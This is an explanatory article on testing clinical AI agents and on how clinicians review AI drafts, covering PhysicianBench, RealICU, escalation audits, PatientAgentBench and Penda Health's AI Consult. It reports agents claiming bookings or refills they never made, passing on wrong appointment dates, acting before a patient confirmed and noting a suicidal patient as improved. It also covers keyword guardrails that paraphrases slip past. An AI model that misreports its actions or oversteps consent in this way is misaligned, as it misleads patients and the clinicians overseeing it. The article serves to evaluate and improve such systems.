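A test needs a copy of a record system with patients in it, a written task, a list of permitted tool calls, and a way to check what the record contains when the agent has finished. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 such tests, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The patient data come from real Stanford charts, with names removed and dates and some values altered for privacy. The agent accesses the records through FHIR, the standard that commercial record systems use to exchange data, so its requests look much like the ones it would make in a hospital.

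Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues describe a sample task on the project's website. A patient with adrenal insufficiency, whose body makes too little of the hormone cortisol, reports worsening fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The patient asks whether the current dose of hydrocortisone is enough.

1. The agent receives an instruction with its role, the patient's identifier, the date and the documents it must produce.
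2. It searches the record. It can't see the whole chart at once, only the results of the searches it makes, so a lab test it never asks for might as well not exist.
3. It interprets what it found. The patient takes 15 mg a day, the low end of the usual range, so the symptoms may mean that the dose is too small.
4. It acts by creating a cardiology referral in the record system.
5. It saves a plan with a new morning and afternoon dose, a follow-up date, and what to do if the symptoms persist.
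6. Graders go through six checkpoints. Ordinary code queries the server to see whether the referral exists. For most of the others, a language model compares the agent's written reasoning with a rubric.

The agent passes only if it passes every checkpoint. In a run shown on the website, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six.

Querying the server shows when an agent has written the correct order in its note but never placed it, a mistake that is easy to miss in a transcript. This was the most common problem with actions when Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues compared the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

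The language model that grades the reasoning is less reliable than the code. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used models as graders. Where researchers had compared the graders with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied a lot between tasks. Model graders can also favor long answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. A team that uses one should have clinicians check a sample of its scores.

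### From single orders to whole consultations

Work in this area usually starts with MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers published in 2025. It has 300 tasks written by doctors, such as looking up a lab value or ordering a potassium supplement, and gives the agent at most eight rounds to finish each one. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70 percent of them.

Later scores are much higher. R&D World reports 92.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic ran with extended thinking and the model's native tool use. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes a second version of the MedAgentBench agent with better instructions and a calculator. GPT-4.1 completed 91 percent of the tasks with this version, and 98 percent when the agent also had a memory that stores a new instruction after each failure. But the 300 tasks come from only ten templates,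 so a lesson from one failure can apply to many other tasks, and the gain from memory may partly reflect an agent that has learned the test.

MedAgentBench now does little to distinguish good agents from better ones, and most of its tasks take a single step. The newer tests are longer or use messier data. *CHI-Bench* (2026) covers insurance and care management work governed by detailed policies. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents raw scans, pathology slides and patient databases.

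| Test | Typical task | Agent's model | Passed in one run | Passed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | One lookup or order | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.3% | not reported |
| PhysicianBench | A specialist consultation, about 27 tool calls | GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| CHI-Bench | An insurance or care management case, about 54 steps | GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| HealthAgentBench | Analysis of raw scans, slides or records | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.3% | one run only |

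The HealthAgentBench result is the most recent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 50.7 percent of the 75 tasks, five fewer tasks than Opus 5.5, so one run can't show which agent is best. The scores are low partly because Liu, Zhang and colleagues bundled several questions into one task to keep agents from passing by guessing, and a single wrong answer fails the whole task. The PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench scores for GPT-5.5 date from spring 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

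The failures in PhysicianBench were mostly omissions. Across 12 models, about half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, but when Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues looked closely at the two best models, they found few outright wrong conclusions. The agents' answers were usually in the right area but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The agents also made some plain factual errors, such as when Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a type of acid-reducing drug listed in the chart.

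### The arithmetic of long tasks

Part of the gap between short and long tasks comes from the way small errors compound. If errors are independent and each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without a mistake is:

pⁿ

If each step independently has a 98 percent chance of success, the chance that all steps in a 20-step task succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. For 27 tool calls, the average in a PhysicianBench task, it is about 58 percent.

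| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

An agent can make only about one error in 390 steps if it is to finish 95 percent of 20-step tasks without a mistake. Measuring a rate that low with any precision would take thousands of trials if a team tested steps one at a time, which is a good reason to test whole tasks.

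Independence is a strong assumption, and the actual share of error-free tasks could be higher or lower than it predicts. An agent that averages 98 percent accuracy per step makes an average of 0.4 errors per 20-step task. Depending on how those errors are distributed, anywhere from 60 to 98 percent of tasks could be error-free. The share is 60 percent if no task contains more than one error, because 40 percent of tasks then contain one. It is 98 percent if all the errors fall in 2 percent of tasks, with every step in them wrong.

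The repeated runs in PhysicianBench suggest that real errors probably cluster, because some cases are harder than others. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.5 and its runs had been independent, it would have passed about 10 percent of tasks in all three runs (0.463³) and about 85 percent in at least one. Instead, it passed 28 percent in all three and an estimated 57 percent in at least one. The agent seems to get some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. A product team can try to identify the second group and send those cases to a person. Running the agent again is a poor remedy for the hardest cases.

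An agent can also do better than the formula suggests by correcting its own mistakes. If it corrects half of them before they matter, its effective success rate rises to 99 percent per step, which gives 82 percent over 20 steps.

The formula overestimates success when the 98 percent comes from short tests and later steps are harder. In a long task, the agent has more text to search and more chances to rely on something it misread earlier. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues found that most documentation failures followed from an earlier error. An agent that misreads a lab result may then write a careful, internally consistent note based on the misreading, which makes the mistake harder for a reviewer to spot.

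### Better recommendations and more harmful ones in intensive care

Long records are hardest to handle in an intensive care unit, where a patient's condition can change within the hour. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language model agents could keep up with those changes. The agents only gave advice, and nobody acted on it.

The researchers took 94 stays by different patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. They balanced the sample by patient outcome and by whether the stay was longer than 96 hours. They divided each stay into 30-minute windows and picked about ten per stay, mostly busy ones. At each window, the agent saw only what had happened so far. It had to judge whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, list the acute problems, and recommend up to five actions for the next hour.

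Most tests built on old records treat whatever the clinicians did as the right answer. Shen and colleagues instead had at least two of five senior intensive care physicians independently judge each window after reading the whole stay, including what happened later. The physicians rated the recorded actions as best practice, acceptable or potentially harmful, and added actions the team should have taken. They also listed "red flags", actions that would be dangerous for this patient at this moment. The researchers dropped windows on which the physicians disagreed, which left 930.

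The ratings support the decision not to copy the clinicians. The physicians rated 5.2 percent of the 2,196 recorded actions as potentially harmful, and 10 percent of the windows contained at least one such action.

Shen and colleagues compared several ways of giving a model the patient's history. A retrieval system looked up five time windows from the stay that seemed relevant. Their own agent, ICU-Evo, kept a structured memory containing recent measurements, trends, critical events, a running summary of the stay, and hypotheses about what was unusual in this patient. A recommendation counted as a hit if it matched one the physicians endorsed.

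| Model | Method | Hit rate for recommended actions | Share of recommendations matching a red flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Retrieval | 0.480 | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.4 | ICU-Evo | 0.676 | 0.473 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Retrieval | 0.496 | 0.216 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ICU-Evo | 0.676 | 0.300 |
| Qwen3-235B | Retrieval | 0.453 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-235B | ICU-Evo | 0.526 | 0.117 |

With GPT-5.4, the memory raised the hit rate by 19.6 points but also doubled the share of harmful suggestions, from 23.4 to 47.3 percent. A team that tracked only the hit rate would have missed the increase in harmful suggestions. The same agent correctly judged whether the patient was getting better or worse in only 31 percent of windows, slightly below the rate expected from random guessing among three answers.

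A language model sorted the 394 harmful suggestions by type. Most belonged to four kinds of treatment:

- 135 concerned blood pressure and circulation, including pressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure.
- 64 concerned giving fluids or removing them with diuretics.
- 54 concerned blood thinners.
- 53 concerned ventilators and sedation.

These treatments can save lives, but they can also kill a patient who has a contraindication. Shen and colleagues found that the agents tended to recognize part of a syndrome and propose the full treatment bundle before anyone had ruled out contraindications. For example, a hypothetical patient with a fever and low blood pressure might have sepsis, and the usual bundle for sepsis includes a large volume of fluid. If a failing heart is causing the low blood pressure, that fluid could fill the patient's lungs. Proposing a full bundle can raise the hit rate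 along with the harm rate, because the bundle is likely to contain at least one action that the physicians endorsed.

The other recurring problem was anchoring, in which an agent settled on an early interpretation and kept it after the evidence changed. ICU-Evo held about six hypotheses per patient, and 80 percent of them predicted an exception, such as poor tolerance of a drug. These hypotheses pushed the agent toward rescue treatment even when the current evidence for it was weak. When the researchers removed them from the Qwen version, its hit rate rose from 0.526 to 0.601.

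Better recommendations may not have to come with more harm. With the hypotheses removed from its memory, Gemini scored 0.555 on hits and 0.088 on harm, better than retrieval on both measures. But removing any one of the memory's other four parts cut Gemini's harm rate by about as much, which is hard to explain by what those parts do. Shen and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so a second run might give different results.

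The harm rates may be too high. The physicians knew how each stay ended, and may have flagged some suggestions that looked reasonable at the time. Software matched the agents' suggestions to the red flags by similarity of meaning, so it could count a cautious version of a treatment as the dangerous one. Neither problem obviously explains the doubling, because the researchers scored both versions of the GPT-5.4 agent the same way.

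### Knowing when to hand over

Much of the safety of a deployment rests on the agent escalating the right cases. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested this in October 2026 with 400 synthetic episodes. They wrote 40 scenarios, such as a refill request or a call to a nurse line, gave each two wordings, and made five variants of every one:

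- In the clean variant, the information is complete and consistent.
- In the missing variant, a fact needed for the decision is absent.
- In the stale variant, an outdated summary appears after the newer information.
- In the conflict variant, two sources disagree, or the patient plays down a worrying finding.
- In the late-risk variant, a warning sign arrives after the request.

The agent must answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. The right choice can change with the variant. A refill of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine is routine when the record is clean, but the agent should ask for clarification when the dose is missing and escalate when the patient later mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss.

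Good performance on clean episodes did not reliably predict good performance on the others. The strongest of the five models, Qwen3.5-9B, chose an acceptable action in 97 percent of clean episodes, 94 percent of stale ones, 78 percent of those with a conflict and 69 percent of those with missing information. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in 91 percent of clean episodes but in none of those with a conflict. Even when told to watch for these problems, the models missed 32 to 97 percent of the escalations they should have made.

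The models often identified the danger but failed to act on it. Gemma-3-4B named the symptoms of excess thyroid hormone in its stated reason, then asked a clarifying question instead of escalating. After a patient disclosed suicidal thoughts, Qwen3-1.7B drafted a note describing the patient as improved and rated its confidence at 90 percent. The models' stated confidence averaged 83 to 95 percent and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. A rule that escalated whenever confidence was low brought no benefit.

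Zheng and colleagues then added a guardrail. Three fixed rules searched the text for phrases that suggest a conflict (C), missing information (M) or a high-risk symptom (H). Each was worth 1 if it found a match and 0 otherwise. The controller combined them with the model's confidence into a risk score:

R = w_u(1 − confidence) + w_c C + w_m M + w_h H

The weights w set how much each signal counts. Above a high threshold, the controller escalated the case whatever the model had chosen. Above a lower one, it replaced an answer with a clarifying question. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds on 80 episodes, penalizing a missed escalation five times as heavily as an unnecessary one, and tested them on the other 320.

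The controller cut missed escalations to between 12 and 24 percent. For Qwen3-1.7B, misses fell from 97 to 16 of the 100 cases that needed escalation, but the controller raised about 34 false alarms among the other 220. The tradeoff was much worse for the strongest model, where the controller caught eight more cases but added about 12 false alarms.

The researchers then replaced ten phrases that each rule recognized with paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath" and "unspecified" for "not stated". Each rule had found all ten originals but found none of the paraphrases. The rules matched strings of letters, and their author knew the scenarios when writing them, so the benchmark mostly tested them on phrases they were built to match. One rule also wrongly matched "pharmacy, lot number" as a numb arm, because those words contain "arm" and "numb".

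The drop to zero exaggerates the weakness, because the researchers chose paraphrases that would avoid the rules. Real messages would contain some wording that the rules catch and some that they miss. But a clinic can't know the proportions in advance, and patients describe symptoms in more ways than any list can include. Matching by meaning instead of by letters found 90 percent of the paraphrased symptoms but only 30 percent of the paraphrases for missing information.

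All five models were small enough to run on a laptop, and a single author decided which action was right in each episode. The miss rates are therefore weak evidence about the large commercial models in most products. The result about the controller applies more widely, because a list of phrases has the same gaps whichever model it is used with.

### Routine requests from complicated patients

In the tests so far, the agent receives its information in writing and doesn't talk to anyone, but a patient-facing agent has to ask for much of what it needs to know. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to play the patient. Each simulated patient had a medical history, a personality and a reason for getting in touch. The agent could see the medical record but not the reason, and it had 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, virtual visits and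 account details. The Amazon team tested ten models on 1,200 scenarios each.

The five main kinds of failure were:

- The agent asked too few clinical questions before acting. Even the four strongest models passed on triage, the judgment of how urgent a case is, in only 76 to 88 percent of conversations. The weakest passed in 32 percent.
- It recognized suicidal thoughts but did not give the number of a crisis line. This accounted for nearly all of the rare outright safety failures among the strongest models.
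- It reported a booking or refill that it had never made. Weak models did this often and the strongest almost never.
- It passed on a tool's result without checking it. Some Claude models repeatedly told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the system had booked July 3.
- It acted before the patient had confirmed. One simulated patient replied, "Wait, did you actually send that?"

Agents at every level usually escalated obvious emergencies, and the strongest scored slightly higher on severe cases than on mild ones. Agents did worst on triage when a patient with several illnesses and a long medication list made a request that sounded administrative, such as refilling a drug or changing a pharmacy. The agent would complete the transaction, although a nurse might have asked how the patient was doing. The problem was worse with terse, stoic or skeptical patients because they volunteered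 less. The renewals in Utah carry the same risk.

Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend building some of these behaviors into the software around the model. A fixed rule could supply the crisis line number. A keyword-triggered rule would have the same weakness as the escalation controller, so a safer design might show the number in every conversation about mental health. The team also rewrote its agent's instructions to require clinical screening, and pass rates rose to nearly 99 percent on every measure. Because the team used the benchmark's scores and explanations to design the changes, the gain might be smaller on cases from outside the benchmark.

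Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded the conversations. Both were also among the ten models tested, and they came first and second. The graders didn't see which model had produced a conversation, but they could still have preferred a style like their own. To check the grading, eight clinicians scored 75 of the conversations. The graders' scores came within one point of the clinicians' in 79 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the measure. This standard is forgiving because the scale has only five points and 3 is a pass, so a failing 2 and a passing 3 count as agreement. On safety, the graders gave scores almost a full point lower than the clinicians did on average, so clinicians might have passed more of the conversations.

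### Testing before launch

A public benchmark helps a team choose a model, but the team still has to test its own agent with its own tools and rules. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on how to do this. They argue that checking each part separately is necessary but not enough, because many failures arise from how the model, its memory and its tools interact. They also point out that an agent may take different steps each time it starts from the same point, so a test has to define which variations are acceptable instead of requiring one exact sequence.

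The least expensive method is to reuse recorded runs. The team saves the messages, tool calls and results from earlier tests, including every failure, and grades them with code, a language model and clinician reviews of a sample. When the team changes the model or the instructions, it runs the new version from the same starting points and compares the results. But if the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, the recording has no answer, and the team needs a simulated patient or record system to continue.

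A team can use such a system to test the whole action sequence. For the Utah patient whose doctor had told her to stop lisinopril because her potassium was too high, the team would load a synthetic record with an active prescription and have a simulated patient request a renewal. At the end, code would check that no prescription had gone out and that the case was in a doctor's queue. The team could then vary the case as Zheng and colleagues did, by removing the potassium result, adding an outdated summary that calls the drug well tolerated, or having the patient mention the doctor's instruction only after the agent has agreed to the renewal. It should also vary the patient's wording, because a guardrail may catch only one of two phrases that mean much the same thing, such as "My doctor took me off it" and "I'm supposed to hold that one for now."

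Each version should run several times, since GPT-5.5's results show that passing once can be very different from passing reliably. But repeated variations on one patient are not independent evidence. Zheng and colleagues ran 320 test episodes but based their uncertainty calculation on the 32 distinct scenarios. By the rule of three, an agent that makes no errors in 32 scenarios could still have an error rate of about 9 percent.

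The last step before launch is usually a silent run, also called shadow mode. The agent receives live cases and records what it would have done, but the software blocks every action and message. Staff handle the cases as usual, and reviewers compare the two sets of decisions. This exposes the agent to real misspellings, missing records and odd requests that nobody thought to simulate. When the agent and the staff disagree, reviewers have to decide who was right, because staff make mistakes too, as the ratings in RealICU showed. A silent agent also can't ask the patient anything, so reviewers can see what it would do first but not what would have followed.

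All these methods leave some questions unanswered. Simulated patients in PatientAgentBench kept the same personality throughout a conversation, but a real person may become frightened halfway through and stop answering. No synthetic record can show whether a patient took the drug or ended up in the hospital. Results from tests before launch also go out of date as the model, the hospital's software and the patients change. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time.

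The benchmarks also leave out the clinician who would review the agent's work. RealICU counts a harmful suggestion the same whether a tired doctor would have approved it or any doctor would have rejected it immediately. Measuring whether clinicians would catch harmful suggestions requires having them review the agent's actual output.

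## Doctors checking AI drafts, and an AI checking clinicians in Kenya

Much of the evidence on whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes comes from software that drafts replies to patients' messages. A clinician has to approve each draft before it goes out, but in a simulation, most doctors let through dangerous errors that had been planted in the drafts. A group of clinics in Kenya has tried the reverse, with an AI checking clinicians' work. Clinicians there made fewer errors, although a later trial found no clear benefit for patients.

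### Drafted replies in the doctor's inbox

Many American patients write to their doctors through a portal connected to their electronic health record. In April 2023 Epic announced a pilot in which a language model drafts the replies. Many health systems have since rolled the feature out broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology.

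Suppose a patient writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight, and asks whether ibuprofen would help.

1. The record system sends the message to the model with some context, such as the last visit note and earlier messages.
2. The model writes a reply, which appears in the doctor's inbox with the message.
3. The doctor edits the draft, leaves it as it is, or ignores it and writes a new reply.
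4. The doctor presses send. Until then, the patient sees nothing.

The last step is prior review, which Utah also relies on in the first phase of its renewal pilot. If the doctor sends a draft that recommends ibuprofen and rest, a patient with a blood clot may stay home.

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), radiation oncologists read GPT-4's replies to simulated questions from cancer patients. They judged that about 7 percent of the replies could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and 0.6 percent could cause death. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. TechTarget reported that the team concluded drafts can lighten the workload only if a clinician reviews them.

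Clinicians ignore most AI drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts from Stanford's record system and found that clinicians had used 132, or about 8 percent. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* describes an early pilot in which clinicians used 20 percent of drafts over five weeks. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in other live pilots, where nearly all the drafts that clinicians did use needed editing.

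AI drafts save little time. Clinicians at New York University saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7 percent, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Any extra checking could cancel that gain. An analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, summarized in *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* (2026), found that drafts can add work. The clearer benefit is reduced mental effort. In the early pilot, clinicians' scores on a task load scale fell from 61 to 47, although they replied no faster.

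Draft quality also depends on the product. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated Epic's draft replies to 51 patient messages below those from two models that the institution managed itself. The gap was larger for completeness and empathy than for correctness.

### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested the approval step directly in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the results. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error:

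- One had a typo in the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error, and 35 to 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five of the 20 caught the ketoacidosis, and one caught all four errors. Afterward, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use.

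The two ranges imply that, for each faulty draft, at least 20 percent of the doctors made edits but left the mistake in. Hospitals often track how much clinicians change the drafts, but a doctor can shorten a message or soften its tone without checking its medical content.

The sample was small, and the patients were fictitious. Every doctor worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing a reply from scratch.

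A smaller experiment did make that comparison, and fewer answers were rated harmful when surgeons worked from AI drafts. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways. Other surgeons in the group rated the answers without knowing how they had been produced. They rated 14 answers as harmful when the surgeon had written from scratch, 7 when the surgeon had edited a draft, and 5 when the surgeon had told the model what to change.

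So careless review of a good draft can still produce a safer reply than a busy doctor writing alone. But these were general questions, which a model can answer well without knowing the patient. The surgeons' own answers were also short, averaging 90 characters against 335 for edited drafts, and some may have seemed harmful because they left so much out.

### Why doctors miss the errors

The number of messages is part of the problem. The Stanford data set contained nearly 247,000 threads from three months. Most drafts contain nothing dangerous, which Biro and colleagues suggested may have made their participants less vigilant.

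Time pressure adds to the problem. In the cataract experiment, surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds on a draft they could edit and 52 seconds on a reply they wrote themselves. When they changed a draft, though, it took them 50 seconds, so nearly all of the time saved came from the 76 percent of drafts they left unchanged. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

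Mistakes are also harder to spot in fluent writing. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. People can evidently check a machine's text well in some settings. But a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, while a language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of the reply.

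Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch because nothing on the screen reveals them. The ketoacidosis draft may have been good advice for a stomach virus. To see what is wrong with it, a doctor has to go back to the parent's message and work out what a proper reply would contain, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

The evidence that people miss omissions more often than other errors is mixed. In the Stanford data, Chen and colleagues found that the drafts clinicians used had fewer errors overall than the ones they discarded (0.27 per draft compared with 0.69), but relatively more missed escalations. The finding on escalations is weak, because an AI checker labeled the errors and the difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to one or two errors at most. In Biro's simulation, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes, according to *LLM Judges Verify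 Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), but they were bad at catching both.

Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not seem to protect doctors from automation bias. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of AI literacy training.

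In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings by pathologists. It misled the pathologists in 12 of those, which is about 10 percent of its errors and 0.2 percent of all readings. That is much better than the results for drafted messages, perhaps because a pathologist can see the tissue image and form an opinion from it directly.

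### Remedies for weak review

Links to sources are a popular remedy because they let a doctor check a claim without having to search for evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians first answered dermatology questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answers, judged whether the cited sources supported them, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

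The problem was wrong answers with convincing citations. The table covers cases in which the physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one.

| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No source supported the assistant | 23 of 25 | 92% |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 | 35% |

These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign physicians to them at random. A physician who already found the assistant persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Every physician saw citations, so the study also can't show how the same answers would have done without them. Still, a link doesn't guarantee that a doctor will notice a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar weakness in visual explanations, which did not eliminate the harm from biased AI advice in a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues.

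Another approach, recommended by Amoei and colleagues, is for clinicians to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. The order can affect the model as well as the doctor. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3 percent when it answered first. A model that has seen the doctor's answer is therefore a poor independent check. Writing a full reply to a message first would make the draft pointless, but a doctor could mark the message as urgent or routine before the draft appears. That would take a few seconds and might help the doctor notice the swollen calf.

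A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If doctors miss 65 percent of errors, a second reviewer misses 42 percent, and the two fail independently, then the share that gets past both is:

0.65 × 0.42 ≈ 27 percent

The 42 percent comes from Chen and colleagues' best AI checker, which had access to the same clinicians' replies to similar messages. It found 59 of the 102 errors that a physician had identified in 100 drafts. But more than half of the errors it reported were not on the physician's list, and a doctor who receives that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

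The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where clinicians are wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases. If an audit found that both were wrong in 1.5 percent, the second reviewer would be missing about twice as many of the first's errors as the hospital had assumed. They propose that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting a tool, but their own calculations suggest that few could run a large enough audit. With a strict limit on overlap, even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

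AI reviewers are particularly bad at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues removed facts from clinical notes and asked models to rate the complete and incomplete versions. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, eight reviewer designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. Rewording the instructions didn't help much.

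Having the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note did help. The more sensitive version caught 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the complete ones. A similar checker for messages could list "swollen calf" and "long flight" and check whether the reply addresses them. It might still approve a reply that mentions both facts without saying that together they suggest a clot.

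The evidence for the other remedies is indirect:

- **Forced edits.** Software could refuse to send a draft until the doctor has changed it. The results from Biro's simulation are discouraging, since many doctors edited a faulty draft without fixing it. Most of the edits in the cataract experiment deleted or replaced text, and a doctor could satisfy the rule by cutting a sentence. Forced edits would also remove most of the time savings.
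- **Workload limits.** A clinic could cap how many drafts a doctor approves in an hour. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were associated with self-reported major errors. This makes a cap plausible but doesn't show what the limit should be, or that doctors would use the extra time for checking.
- **Planted test errors.** Software could occasionally insert a known mistake, block the message if the doctor tries to send it, and then reveal the mistake. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way. Biro's simulation shows that planted errors can measure how much reviewers miss, but not whether regular testing makes them more careful.

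Planted errors seem the most promising of these three because they let a hospital measure the share of mistakes its reviewers catch, which it can't do with an override rate. The hospital would need to pool results across many doctors, since each would see too few planted errors in a year for a reliable rate.

### An AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical education and a year of supervised practice and often works without a doctor nearby. Penda's AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads what the clinical officer types and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

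1. The clinician fills in part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on to the next part.
2. The record system sends the notes so far to the model, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own protocols.
3. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark. Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
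4. The clinician decides what to do. If the notes change, the model checks them again.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The team also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

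The study ran from January 30 to April 18, 2025, in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. The final groups, 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, handled about 39,600 visits in total. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period | Visits with an error despite a final green |
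|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% | 33.6% |

These reductions are relative. In the main period, AI Consult prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from roughly 57 to 49 percent. About half of visits still had one by the panel's standard. The panel's ratings were rather uncertain, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

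The ratings may also overstate the improvement in care. The physicians saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but never wrote down the answer would be rated higher after starting to record it. Fuller notes could explain part of the large drop in history errors, but they explain the fall in wrong prescriptions less convincingly.

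OpenAI paid for the study, and its employees helped to analyze it. The random assignment and blinded ratings offer some protection against bias.

### Getting clinicians to heed the warnings

In the first month, clinicians mostly carried on as before. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At the start, it was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, even though the software logged the comparison group's warnings without showing them to clinicians.

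Part of the problem was that the system had slowed down as more clinicians used it, so warnings arrived too late. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases where a warning had helped, and showed clinicians how their unresolved warnings compared with those of their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it. The clinicians who ignored the most warnings improved at first and then slipped back.

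Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits whose first check came back red fell from 45 to 35 percent. However, their median visit took longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which is a considerable drawback for a crowded clinic.

Two patients in the study's 12 safety reports died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have access to AI Consult. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. That clinician had access to the tool, and it issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. But this happened in the first month, when warnings did not always appear on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

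### The trial with patient outcomes

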